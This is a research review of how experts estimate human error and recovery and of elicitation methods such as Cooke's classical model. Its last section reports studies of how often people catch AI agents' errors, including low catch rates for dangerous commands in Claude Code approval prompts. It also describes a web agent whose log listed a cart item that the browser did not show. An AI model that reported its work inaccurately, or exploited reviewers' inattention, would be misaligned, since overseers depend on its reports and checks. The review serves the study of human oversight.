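Telling experts to put themselves in the operator's place is unlikely to solve the problem. Tullis and Feder cite studies in which neither warnings about the bias nor rewards for overcoming it helped. They conclude that people go wrong mainly because they lack good cues about what others know, not because they rely too heavily on their own experience. More technical information may not help either. *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others* (Loewenstein, Moore and Weber, 2006) reports experiments in which participants predicting how uninformed people would perform valued extra information even when having it reduced their earnings. An expert would probably learn more from watching a few crews who don't know what is coming.

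### Judging the failure without its complications

Experts usually judge a written description of a failure, and may not notice what it omits. The psychological study *Fault trees* (1978) tested this with diagrams that sort the ways a system can fail into branches. People were "quite insensitive" to what the researchers had left out. They also judged a branch more important when the researchers split it in two, so an estimate can depend on how an analysis is laid out as well as on what it contains.

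An analyst who overlooks some of the ways a crew could fail can greatly underestimate the risk. Suppose the analyst lists three ways, each with a 2% chance, and estimates a total of about 6%. If there are two more, each with a 10% chance, and all five are independent, the real figure is about 24%. The shorter list may feel more convincing. Kahneman and Klein note that people's confidence often depends on how well the information fits together rather than on how good it is. A description with one fault and one clear symptom fits together very well.

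People usually have to take over when other things are going wrong too. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on the operators of automated plants, that an operator who takes over needs above-average skill and a below-average workload. But the workload is likely to be heavier than average, and a mass of flashing red lights adds to the confusion.

The 737 MAX simulator test is the clearest example of this error, because Boeing left out the alerts that a faulty sensor would trigger. The nuclear studies suggest that correcting such omissions is not enough to make estimates accurate. The organisers gave the analysts detailed information about the scenarios, and most still underestimated the hardest tasks. Those analysts knew about the complications but misjudged how much trouble they would cause.

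An incomplete description can also leave out things that help the crew. Analysts were too pessimistic about the crews that started bleed and feed late, perhaps because they gave too little weight to the extra time and clearer signs of trouble those crews had by then.

### How automation weakens the person

An estimate that is accurate for a skilled operator may be wrong for someone who has spent years watching a machine do the work. Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people with the tasks that designers could not automate, while taking away the practice they need to do those tasks well.

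Manual skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has mainly been monitoring may no longer be good at manual control. Such an operator can overcorrect, making the process swing back and forth, and then struggle to tell whether the fault or the corrections are causing the swings. Operators also need time to work out what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who must take over in seconds has to act on much less information.

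Monitoring is difficult too. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Having them write down readings does not guarantee attention, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. A control system may also compensate for a developing fault, hiding it until the system can no longer compensate. By then the plant is already in a bad state, and the operator has had little warning.

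Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed later experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it, so hiring more experienced operators would not fully solve the problem. Two years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* concluded from case studies in three fields that technology had become faster and more reliable but Bainbridge's ironies remained. Case studies can show that a problem persists, but not how many recoveries it prevents.

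Most drivers who hit the object in the Volvo track test were looking at the road, which suggests that competition for attention is only part of the problem.

If automation weakens people in these ways, an estimate of how often they recover from failures that was right for a prototype will become too optimistic as the product improves. For example, a system might fail once in 100 hours, with people recovering 99% of the time, so that an unrecovered failure happens once in 10,000 hours. Engineers then make the system ten times as reliable, but its users get out of practice and recover only 90% of the time. Unrecovered failures still happen once in 10,000 hours, but an analyst who kept the 99% estimate would predict one in 100,000.

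Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene. But her argument cannot explain why nuclear analysts misjudged crews in a simulator, since those crews were licensed operators who trained regularly and knew that something would go wrong during the session.

### Pressure towards a favourable answer

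A favourable estimate can save a company a lot of work because it often lets engineers design a car or aircraft to a less strict standard.

The evidence that commercial and organisational pressure affects experts' estimates is mostly indirect. Khastgir and colleagues warned that car companies tend to favour lower integrity levels because of development costs, but their workshop did not test whether cost influenced anyone's rating. Kahneman and Klein observe that organisations typically suppress doubts and objections as they commit to a major plan. This could discourage an engineer from reopening a rating late in a project, though Kahneman and Klein were writing about organisations in general. Boeing had a commercial interest in its assumptions about pilots, but we can't tell from the assumptions alone whether that interest shaped them.

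Researchers could test whether cost influences these estimates by giving the same faults to engineers who would have to pay for a stricter design and to similar engineers who would not. They could also check whether companies' estimates cluster just above the 90% boundary between C3 and C2. If cost is the main influence, estimates should be too favourable mostly near such boundaries, and the error should shrink when the estimate has no consequences.

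The nuclear studies come close to meeting the second condition. The analysts were taking part in research, and a low failure probability would not have saved any plant the cost of a new pump. They were still too optimistic about the hardest tasks, so optimism does not require a financial motive. Pressure may make the optimism worse in commercial work.

Experts can also have reasons to be strict. An engineer who approves a dangerous design may get the blame for an accident, while an unnecessary safeguard may only raise the project's cost. Which pressure is stronger probably depends on the company and on who reviews the engineer's work.

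### Why experts are sometimes too pessimistic

Explanations that predict only optimism don't fit some of the evidence well. BMW's experts rated faults as more disturbing than less experienced drivers did. Nuclear analysts overestimated how many of the late crews would keep failing, and when Kirwan's assessors were wrong, they were usually too pessimistic.

The BMW result is the least troubling, because the ratings did not measure how many drivers would cope. The two nuclear results need an explanation, since they concerned the probability of failure.

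*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) offers a theory of why people overestimate their scores on difficult tests and underestimate them on easy ones. It proposes that people have imperfect information about how they did, so they sensibly keep their estimates close to what they expected beforehand. They know even less about how others did, so their estimates of other people's scores stay even closer to their prior expectations.

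The same reasoning can apply to an expert who predicts how crews will perform. In simplified form,

estimate = *w* × prior expectation + (1 − *w*) × evidence about this task,

where *w* is between 0 and 1 and is larger when the evidence is weaker. Suppose an analyst expects crews to fail a typical task 15% of the time and has only weak evidence about particular tasks, so *w* is 0.7. If the evidence is right on average, the analyst's estimates will be as follows.

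| Task | True chance of failure | Typical estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1% | 11% |
| Average | 15% | 15% |
| Hard | 80% | 35% |

This analyst ranks the tasks correctly but is too pessimistic about the easy one and much too optimistic about the hard one. The nuclear analysts' estimates for the hardest tasks look much like this, and so do Kirwan's results, if most of the errors in his test came from ordinary work. The theory also fits the pessimism about the late crews, all seven of which succeeded, but the standard rule for dependency explains much of that pessimism by itself. Moore and Healy developed their theory for people taking quizzes, so applying it here is an inference.

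Lack of feedback passes this test best because it keeps *w* high. An expert who had seen many crews face misleading indicators would have stronger evidence about such tasks and would rely less on a typical figure. Missing context also passes, since a task description can leave out things that would help the crew as well as things that would hinder them. Foreknowledge, operators' weakened skills and pressure to save money all make estimates more optimistic, so none of them can be the whole explanation. Bainbridge's argument is still important for drivers and pilots, who may go years without practising on a real failure. Foreknowledge probably adds to the optimism when the fault is hard to diagnose. Financial pressure is a plausible cause but has the least direct evidence.

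An expert who makes this error may look cautious in an overall score. If the analyst in the table judged nine easy tasks and one hard one, the average estimated failure rate would be about 13%, compared with a true average of about 9%. A reviewer who checked only the average would conclude that the analyst was too pessimistic, even though the analyst predicted fewer than half the failures on the hard task, which most crews fail.

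## Which elicitation methods make expert judgments better calibrated?

Most safety experts never find out how good their estimates are. An analyst can test them by adding seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. Structured expert elicitation is a fixed, documented procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts and combining them, and some forms of it include seed questions.

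Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues ran a test of this kind for the Australian Department of Defence (*Improving expert forecasts in reliability*). The department needed to know how many aircraft of a certain type, which the paper calls the Skua, it would lose over the life of the fleet. Australia had never flown the Skua, so experts had to judge how Australian losses would differ from those of a foreign air force, for example because of the weather or inexperienced crews. Twenty specialists, from new graduates to principal engineers, answered 17 questions about the Skua and 14 seed questions, mostly about past events. Eleven had looked up or already knew the source of at least one seed answer, which left nine for the analysis.

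The experts gave 90% ranges, which should have contained the true answer about 12 or 13 times in 14. The typical expert's ranges contained it five times (36%). A well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 800,000 attempts. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted who did better, though nine people are too few to rule out a connection.

### Averaging, discussion and the form of the question

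When Hemming and colleagues averaged the nine experts' distributions with equal weight, the average was better calibrated than any single expert. Its 90% ranges contained the true answer for 13 of the 14 questions, or 93%. No range could have contained the fourteenth answer, because it was at the top of the possible scale and the researchers had moved every estimate slightly away from the ends so that their software could process it.

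Averaging helps because overconfident experts tend to make different errors. Suppose one expert thinks between 1% and 3% of drivers would fail to correct a fault, and another thinks between 10% and 20%. An equal average gives each opinion half the probability, so the combined 90% range runs from just above 1% to just below 20%. This range allows for both opinions but is wider than either. In the Skua study, the combined ranges were about twice as wide as a typical expert's.

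Analysts can lose this benefit by averaging the ends of the ranges instead. In the example, that gives 5.5% to 11.5%, which leaves out everything the first expert thought likely. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that Bamber and colleagues tested this shortcut on 33 sets of expert judgments, and that the result failed a standard test of calibration in 18 of them.

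The Skua experts also attended a two-day workshop, where they saw one another's ranges, argued about the reasons and then privately revised their answers. Eight of the nine became better calibrated, with ranges that typically contained two or three more of the 14 true answers, but six still failed the calibration test. The workshop made little difference to the equal average, which had almost no room to improve. A company that can take only one step would therefore probably gain most from asking several people separately, by email if necessary, and averaging their distributions.

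The nuclear studies showed that averaging can't remove an error that most of the panel shares, but a combined range can still serve as a warning. The US teams' estimates for the pump-seal task ran from 0.03 to 1.0. A range covering those estimates would have shown that failure might be likely, which their median did not.

The way analysts ask for a range also affects how overconfident experts are. Hemming and colleagues asked for the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best estimate, and then how confident the expert was that the range contained the truth. They then stretched each range to 90% confidence, rather than asking for a 90% range directly. For example, an expert might expect to lose four aircraft, give a range of two to six and be 60% confident in it. Multiplying the distance on each side of the best estimate by 90/60 gives a range of one to seven. Earlier research found that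 this format reduces overconfidence, because experts can admit that they are only 60% sure. However, some of the Skua experts had not realised how wide their stretched ranges would become.

### How Cooke's classical model scores experts

An equally weighted average gives the worst expert in the group as much influence as the best. In the late 1980s, Roger Cooke and colleagues proposed a method, known as the classical model, that weights each expert by their answers to seed questions.

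For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The truth should have a 5% chance of falling below the low value, a 50% chance of falling below the middle one and a 95% chance of falling below the high one. An expert asked how many crews in 100 would miss a deadline might answer 5, 15 and 40.

The three values divide the scale into four bands. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall in the bottom band, 45% in each of the two middle bands and 5% in the top band. Call these expected shares *p*₁ to *p*₄, and the shares the analyst observes on the seed questions *s*₁ to *s*₄. The relative entropy,

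*I*(*s*, *p*) = Σ *s*ⱼ ln(*s*ⱼ / *p*ⱼ),

is zero when the two sets of shares match and grows as they move apart. With *N* seed questions, the analyst calculates 2*N* × *I*(*s*, *p*) and looks it up in a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. This gives a p-value, the approximate chance that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. Cooke calls the p-value the expert's statistical accuracy.

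Suppose an expert answers ten seed questions. Three true answers fall below the low value, two fall in each of the middle bands and three lie above the high value. Then

*I*(*s*, *p*) = 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.05) + 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.45) ≈ 0.75,

and 2 × 10 × 0.75 is about 15. The p-value is about 0.002, so a well-calibrated expert would get a result this poor about twice in a thousand tries.

An expert could do well on this score by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The model therefore adds a second score, information, which rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the analyst takes the lowest and highest values on record, including all the experts' answers, and extends that span by 10% at each end. The score measures how much more concentrated the expert's distribution is than one spread evenly over the extended span. If the extended span runs from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 10,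 20 and 30 scores 1.19, and one who answers 10, 45 and 80 scores 0.12. For quantities that vary over several powers of ten, as human error probabilities do, the analyst can use a logarithmic scale.

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if their statistical accuracy is below a cut-off. The table shows three invented experts who answered ten seed questions, with a cut-off of 0.05.

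| Expert | True answers in the four bands, lowest to highest | Statistical accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.004 | 0% |
| B | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 88% |
| C | 0, 4, 3, 3 | 0.06 | 1.5 | 0.09 | 12% |

Expert A has the narrowest ranges and gets no weight. This is typical of the model, because statistical accuracy differs far more between experts than information does. In the 33 studies Colson and Cooke analysed, the best expert's accuracy score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. Analysts often try several cut-offs and keep the one that gives the combined group the best score on the seed questions.

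The formula cannot count dangerous surprises more heavily than safe ones, which is a drawback for safety work. If the questions were about how often people fail, the true failure rate was higher than Expert C's high value in three cases out of ten. An expert whose three surprises were all cases where people failed less often than expected would get the same 0.06.

The accuracy score can also fall when an expert's ranges capture more of the true answers. B captured eight out of ten and scored 0.83. An expert who captured all ten, with five in each middle band, would score 0.55, because capturing all ten suggests that the ranges are slightly too wide. Hemming and colleagues point out that many decision-makers would still prefer the expert whose ranges miss fewer answers, and they recommend agreeing before the elicitation on what to reward.

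### Does the weighting work on new questions?

Colson and Cooke compared performance weighting with an equal average in 33 professional studies conducted between 2006 and March 2015. The panels had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. Performance weighting had the higher combined score in 32 of the 33 studies, but the comparison favoured it by using the same seed questions used to set the weights.

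A fair test needs questions that weren't used to set the weights. The questions analysts care about seldom get answers, so Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the seed questions, scored the result on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible 80/20 split. Performance weighting scored better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that one-sided would occur about one time in a thousand.

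Performance weighting typically scored 44% higher than the equal average on the combined score. Its score ranged from less than half the equal average's score to more than seven times it.

Performance weighting did better than equal weighting because it produced narrower ranges, not because it was better calibrated. On questions that weren't used to set the weights, the performance-weighted combinations had about twice the information of the equal-weighted average but only about three-quarters of its statistical accuracy. Colson and Cooke consider that loss small because accuracy scores often differ between experts by several powers of ten. Still, these results give no reason to prefer performance weights if an analyst cares only about calibration.

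An estimate may be usable only if its range is narrow enough. If a panel concludes that between 1% and 30% of drivers would fail to control a fault, an engineer can't tell whether the fault belongs in class C2, which allows up to 10%. If the range were 3% to 9%, the engineer could assign the fault to C2, provided there was good reason to believe the range.

Each test in this record is weak on its own. If a study has ten seed questions and eight are used to set the weights, only two are left for scoring, so the evidence comes from the pattern across studies. Cooke also had an interest in the outcome because he invented the model. But Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani had earlier tried every possible division of the seed questions in 62 studies, many of them older, and performance weighting did better in 45 of the 62.

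Other researchers got less favourable results when they left out one seed question at a time. Clemen, who first asked whether the weights would work on new questions, found that performance weighting performed better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across a set of 28 studies, but not when they expanded the set to 40.

Cooke replied that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weighting, and used a coin to explain why. One expert says the chance of heads is 0.8 and another says 0.2. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the two deserve equal weight, and their combined estimate is 0.5. Now leave out one of the tails. The remaining tosses include one more head than tails, so the first expert looks four times as credible, and the combined chance of tails falls to

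0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

The tester then scores this estimate on the tail that was left out. Leaving out a head shifts the weights the other way and lowers the score just as much. Over ten tosses, the probability that the combination assigns to the actual results falls to about 1% of its original value, even though the experts and the coin haven't changed. The test could therefore miss a real advantage, but we can't tell from this argument how large the advantage is.

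### What the seed questions may miss

Ten seed questions give only a rough measure of an expert's calibration. Suppose an expert's 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time. The expert still has a 38% chance of capturing at least eight of ten seed answers and looking about right. With 20 questions, the chance of capturing at least 16 is 24%. Cooke advises using at least ten, while Hanea and Nane suggest at least 15 for most elicitations. Colson and Cooke found no sign that studies with more seed questions did better on new questions, but no study had more than 17, so they could not test whether 30 or 40 would help.

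A harder problem is that seed questions may test the wrong skill. *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) describes a long dispute between Cooke and two critics, Bolger and Rowe. The critics argue that seed questions mostly test how well people express uncertainty, so someone who knows little but gives sensibly wide ranges could outrank an overconfident specialist. Cooke answers that the weights are supposed to reflect calibration, and that someone who is well calibrated on the seed questions should be well calibrated on the others.

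A psychologist who has watched hundreds of surprised drivers might give accurate middle values but ranges that are much too narrow. The classical model would give this person little or no weight, because it adjusts how much each expert counts but never widens their ranges. The panel would then lose its best source of information about drivers. A group discussion before the final estimates could preserve some of that information, since the other members would hear what the psychologist knows.

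*Measuring the impacts of human and organizational factors on human errors* (Ren, Nane and colleagues, 2024) cites two tests that support Cooke. Researchers compared real experts from earlier studies (49 studies in one test and 44 in the other) with simulated experts whose performance varied only by luck, and concluded that the differences between real experts persisted. This is good evidence that an expert who does well on some seed questions will do well on others of the same kind, but weaker evidence that someone who can predict how often builders misplace steel bars can also predict how often drivers miss a silent failure.

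Bolger and Rowe also doubt that unequal weights are worth the resources they require. Rae and Alexander reviewed research from several fields and found no evidence that fuzzy algorithms, neural networks or other complicated ways of processing expert judgments work better than simple ones. Cooke defends performance weighting by arguing that it gives more informative results. Eggstaff and colleagues also found that its middle values were closer to the truth than those of an equally weighted average in 74% of tests.

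In the Skua study, performance weighting before the workshop narrowed the combined ranges from 63% of the background span to between 45% and 55%, and they still captured 13 of 14 answers. After the workshop, two of the four weighting schemes scored slightly worse than the equal average. Finding seed questions took the department's staff considerable effort, and including them left room for fewer questions about the aircraft. Then more than half the experts became unusable because they had seen an answer. For an ordinary safety rating, an equal average of several experts is probably the better choice. Seed questions are still useful there, because without them nobody would have known about the 36%.

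### Should the experts talk to one another?

The classical model does not require experts to meet, and analysts often interview them one at a time. Three other well-known methods include some exchange between experts, each in a different way.

| Method | How experts exchange views | How the analyst gets one answer |
|---|---|---|
| IDEA | One facilitated discussion between two rounds of private estimates | Usually an equal average of the second estimates |
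| Sheffield framework | A facilitated discussion after private estimates | The group agrees on a single distribution |
| Delphi | Usually written feedback on anonymous answers, over several rounds | Varies, often the median of the final round |

Hemming and colleagues followed IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate) in the Skua study before adding Cooke's weights. They advise recruiting a varied group and report that five to nine experts can be enough. The experts don't have to agree. They make their second estimate privately after the discussion, so a junior engineer who disagrees with the boss can give a different number.

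In the Sheffield framework, the experts have to agree on one probability distribution. The facilitator helps by asking what an impartial observer would reasonably believe after hearing the whole discussion, which is easier to agree on than whose opinion is right. ATHEANA, a method used for nuclear plants, ends in much the same way. The whole group has examined the reasons behind an agreed distribution, but the most confident speaker may have shaped it more than the best-informed one.

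Delphi protects experts from group pressure by keeping them apart and anonymous. Hemming and colleagues note that the name covers a wide range of procedures. Usually, experts see a summary of the group's answers, perhaps with some written reasons, and then revise their own answers. However, experts who misunderstand a question may go through every round without discovering it.

Misunderstandings are a strong reason to let experts discuss the questions. In the Skua workshops, discussion revealed that experts had read one question in two equally reasonable ways, so the facilitators split it in two. A similar discussion might have caught the misunderstandings among the US nuclear teams. The workshop discussions also produced a list of more than 200 factors that could affect losses. A later reviewer can check such a list against what happens, which is impossible with a bare number.

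Facilitators found it harder to manage strong personalities in a room than by email, so the gains depend partly on the facilitators' skill. Every Skua expert used IDEA, so the results can't show whether a Sheffield or Delphi group would have done better. The results support collecting private estimates before anyone speaks, because analysts then have an average that is already well calibrated and a record of how much the discussion changed it.

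Many analysts use none of these methods. *A survey of expert elicitation practices*, based on interviews with 14 reliability analysts, notes that formal methods often take a lot of time and money. NRC staff used to collect experts' opinions on human error and equipment failures informally. Idaho National Laboratory's *Simplified Expert Elicitation Procedure for Risk Assessment of Operating Events* gave the staff a shorter formal procedure that fits their deadlines.

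### Seed questions about human error

Two recent projects used Cooke's model to estimate human error. In one, *Quantitative Assessment of Human Error Probabilities and PSF Multipliers for Railway*, Yang, Kang and Kim (2026) interviewed 16 South Korean railway experts with an average of 29 years' experience. The experts estimated how often train drivers, traffic controllers, maintenance workers and track workers make errors in diagnosis and in action, and how much performance shaping factors, such as workload, change those rates.

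For train drivers, the weighted result was an average error probability of 1.2% for diagnosis and 0.6% for action. The experts thought a very heavy workload would multiply the chance of error by about 23, with a 90% range of 4 to 56.

An analyst's choice between the median and the mean can greatly change a risk estimate. For maintenance workers' errors in diagnosis, the median was 0.01% and the 95th percentile was 0.1%, but the mean was 0.28%. A mean can exceed the 95th percentile only if the top 5% of the distribution includes much higher error rates. Using the median instead of the mean in a risk calculation would make the estimated failure rate 28 times lower.

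Yang and colleagues used 18 seed questions, nine about error probabilities and nine about multipliers. They took three of the "true" answers from the THERP handbook and the rest from RARA, a method for railways, and studies based on it. An expert could therefore score well by agreeing with an older estimate, whether or not workers make errors at that rate. If the older estimate was too low for a difficult task, as most predictions for the hardest nuclear tasks were, an expert who gave a more accurate answer would receive less weight. The published results don't include the experts' scores, so readers can't tell how well the experts matched even the older estimates.

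Ren and colleagues used better seed answers in their study of the Dutch construction industry, taking them from surveys of errors in real tasks in the Australian industry between 1982 and 1993. The 14 experts estimated, for example, how many times in 100,000 someone would read the wrong value from a table or remove temporary supports too early. Ren and colleagues concede that seed questions based on old surveys from another country are the least desirable kind, but they could find nothing closer.

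In the main questions, experts estimated how 14 factors would change the error rate of a checking task, which is normally 1.1 in 1,000. One panel judged five of the factors, another judged five others, and both judged the remaining four. The experts thought that a tired or unwell person would make about 26 times as many errors, and that a simple task would cut errors by more than half.

In the first panel of seven, one expert did so well on the ten seed questions that the optimised weighting used only that person's answers. This expert believed that low stress does not improve performance and left the question about this blank, so the optimised weighting produced no answer to it. Optimising for the best score on ten questions can therefore reduce a panel to a single expert, which elicitation is supposed to avoid. Ren and colleagues used a less selective weighting for their final results.

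Of the 28 seed questions in the two projects, at most two were about anything like recovery. One, in the railway study, was about responding to an alert by carrying out a set procedure. The other was about a train driver recognising an alarm or abnormal reading, assessing the situation and responding. Both correct answers came from an existing method, not from new observations of drivers. None of the construction seed questions was about how often a checker finds a mistake, although the main questions were about a checking task.

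Experts with high weights in these studies have therefore shown at most that they can estimate how often people make errors. Recovery also depends on whether someone notices an existing failure, often while doing something else. The nuclear results suggest that being able to estimate error rates may not be enough to predict recovery, because analysts who specialised in human error still expected too few failures when indicators were misleading.

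### Using what crews have done

Simulator experiments could provide seed questions about recovery. An analyst might describe the simulated Halden accident with the leaking relief valve and ask how many of the seven crews with the false indicator shut off the leak within five minutes. The exact answer is known to be none, because the question is only about those seven crews. Planted errors could likewise provide seed questions about whether reviewers catch mistakes in other people's work.

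If the true answer to a question were none, the analyst would face the same problem as in the Skua study, where the software could not handle a true answer at the end of the scale. Analysts could leave out such questions, but they would lose the cases in which experts were most wrong. A better solution would be a scoring method that accepts whole numbers. The analyst would also need either unpublished results or experts who had not read about the experiment.

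Analysts can also use Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability given new evidence, to combine experts' estimates directly with simulator results. *A Bayesian approach to treat expert-elicited probabilities in human reliability analysis* (Podofillini and Dang, 2013) notes that models of human error always rely heavily on expert judgment because data are limited. *A Bayesian two-stage approach to integrate simulator data and expert judgment* (Greco, Podofillini and Dang, 2023) combines the two sources in a model that also estimates how much the error probability varies. *Bayesian modeling of expert elicitation in human reliability analysis* (2025) develops further theory for using expert judgments where data are scarce.

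A much simpler calculation than theirs shows the main choice an analyst has to make. Treat an expert's estimate *e* as if it came from watching *n* crews. After *f* failures among *m* real crews, the updated failure probability is

(*n* × *e* + *f*) / (*n* + *m*).

Take the nuclear teams' median estimate of 0.13 for the pump-seal task and the four crews that all failed. The result depends heavily on *n*:

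| The estimate counts as much as | Updated chance of failure |
|---|---|
| 2 crews | 0.71 |
| 10 crews | 0.38 |
| 100 crews | 0.16 |

If an analyst gives the experts' judgment the same weight as observations of 100 crews (*n* = 100), the estimate will hardly change even though every real crew failed. Greco and colleagues tested how sensitive their model was to biased experts, a sensible precaution when most of a panel may be optimistic in the same way. But a sensitivity test doesn't measure how biased the experts are. To choose *n* on evidence, the analyst would need the experts' record on earlier questions about recovery, which neither the railway nor the construction study produced.

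## How often do people catch the errors of AI systems and agents?

The railway and construction experts had almost no data on people catching mistakes to test their estimates against. Since 2025, researchers and AI companies have been collecting such data for AI systems by showing people wrong output, some of it planted. They measure the catch rate, the share of errors that a human reviewer detects and stops in time. The results range from about 5% to 92%, so the conditions of a test matter more than any average.

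### Approving an agent's commands

Many AI agents ask a person for approval before they act. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to show users each command by default and wait for their approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how well people read these prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Once in each session, a prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, with a margin of error of about two percentage points.

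Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Habit probably explains much of the drop. But testers who click through prompts quickly may be more likely to reach the fiftieth, so the 5% figure may come from a more careless group.

The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than a developer with a real database. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic had a reason to welcome a low catch rate, because it published the result to support replacing the prompts with an automatic check. Even if developers on their own projects caught dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still miss most of them.

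Anthropic also reports that real users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93% and attributed this to "approval fatigue". An approval rate can't show how many errors people catch, because most commands are safe and deserve approval. If 1,000 prompts include one dangerous command, users who approve 97% will reject about 30 prompts. At the testers' catch rate, the dangerous command has only about a one in seven chance of being among them.

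Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans but a far smaller share of its individual commands. People may read a plan more closely because it comes once and describes the whole job. They may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch errors either.

### Finding bugs in AI-written code

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave reviewers more time and errors that were less obvious. Each of 36 programmers completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained a bug that made an automatic check fail in two, and contained a silent bug that passed the check in the other two. The programmers were told in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions.

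Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent bugs, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, so a different choice of bugs could have produced a very different average. In the easiest task, the agent's code for totaling a member's charges ignored refunds. Participants could find this bug by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing that the balance was not zero, but not by rerunning the example in the instructions.

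The researchers traced how far each participant got with each silent bug.

| What the participant did | Silent bugs | Share of all 71 |
|---|---|---|
| Did something beyond running the required check | 65 | 92% |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 56% |
| Produced evidence that revealed the bug | 35 | 49% |
| Recognised the bug | 30 | 42% |
| Fixed it | 26 | 37% |

Participants fixed two more bugs by other routes. Most misses occurred when people decided what to check. A manager who looked only for signs of activity would have concluded that people had reviewed 92% of the buggy programs. In five cases, participants saw the bug's effects but misread them, much as some Volvo drivers watched an obstacle approach without realising they had to act.

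Some engineers hope to make review easier by asking people to check short assertions instead of whole programs. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which 86 programmers judged AI-written assertions, half of which were wrong. The programmers recognised 49% of the wrong ones and accepted 74% of the correct ones.

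One assertion was about a function that returns the items two lists share. The wrong version failed only if an item appeared twice in the first list. Of the programmers who saw it, 10% recognised that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both old models by 2026. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to notice.

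### Watching an agent use the web

Web-browsing agents can make errors that no automatic check would find. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that shows its plan, its actions and screenshots of the pages it visits. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

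In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. For six participants, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of them noticed, but none of those three arrived at the correct answer. Another participant asked for a pizza and some side dishes. The agent's log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed the log, although the browser showed only two.

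In the last study, participants judged finished answers, half of which were wrong. They had the agent's full record and could use the web. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with the original display.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports higher rates, but many of them reflect the agent's behaviour more than the reviewer's. In the study, 22 people watched videos of OpenAI's web agent, Operator, using mock websites with manipulative designs, such as a box ticked in advance that shared personal data. Participants could let the video run, which counted as approval, or skip the task. Nobody fell for nine of the 16 designs. But when the researchers tested Operator without a human overseer, it avoided 11 designs, including all nine of these, so people had little to catch.

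With the other five designs, Operator had stopped to ask the user what to do. They are a better test of the person:

| Manipulative design | Avoided when overseeing the agent | Avoided when working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Confusingly worded question | 82% | 46% |
| Harmful default setting | 80% | 33% |
| Forced disclosure of information | 50% | 25% |
| Hidden information | 33% | 20% |
| Registration that was not really required | 25% | 40% |

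Only about a dozen people saw each design in each condition, so the individual figures are rough. Overseers did better on four of the five designs, partly because they were cautious. They often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, whether or not they had noticed the trick. This protects the user but leaves the task undone. Overseers also tended to focus on the path the agent had chosen, which made them less aware of the manipulation around it.

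### When doctors get wrong advice

Unlike most of these reviewers, doctors can often answer the question without the AI. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered exam-style questions, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could revise their own. In 48 cases, the doctor's first answer was right and the model's was wrong. The doctors kept their answer in 31 of these cases (65%).

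That rate leaves out doctors whose initial answers were wrong. They would have been less likely to notice a mistake in the advice, so the catch rate across all wrong advice was probably lower. The doctors' overall accuracy still rose from 71% to 83% with the model, even though it led some of them to give up correct answers.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that measured the harm more directly. In summer 2025, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases. These doctors ranked the correct diagnosis first 76% of the time, compared with 90.5% for doctors whose suggestions had no planted errors.

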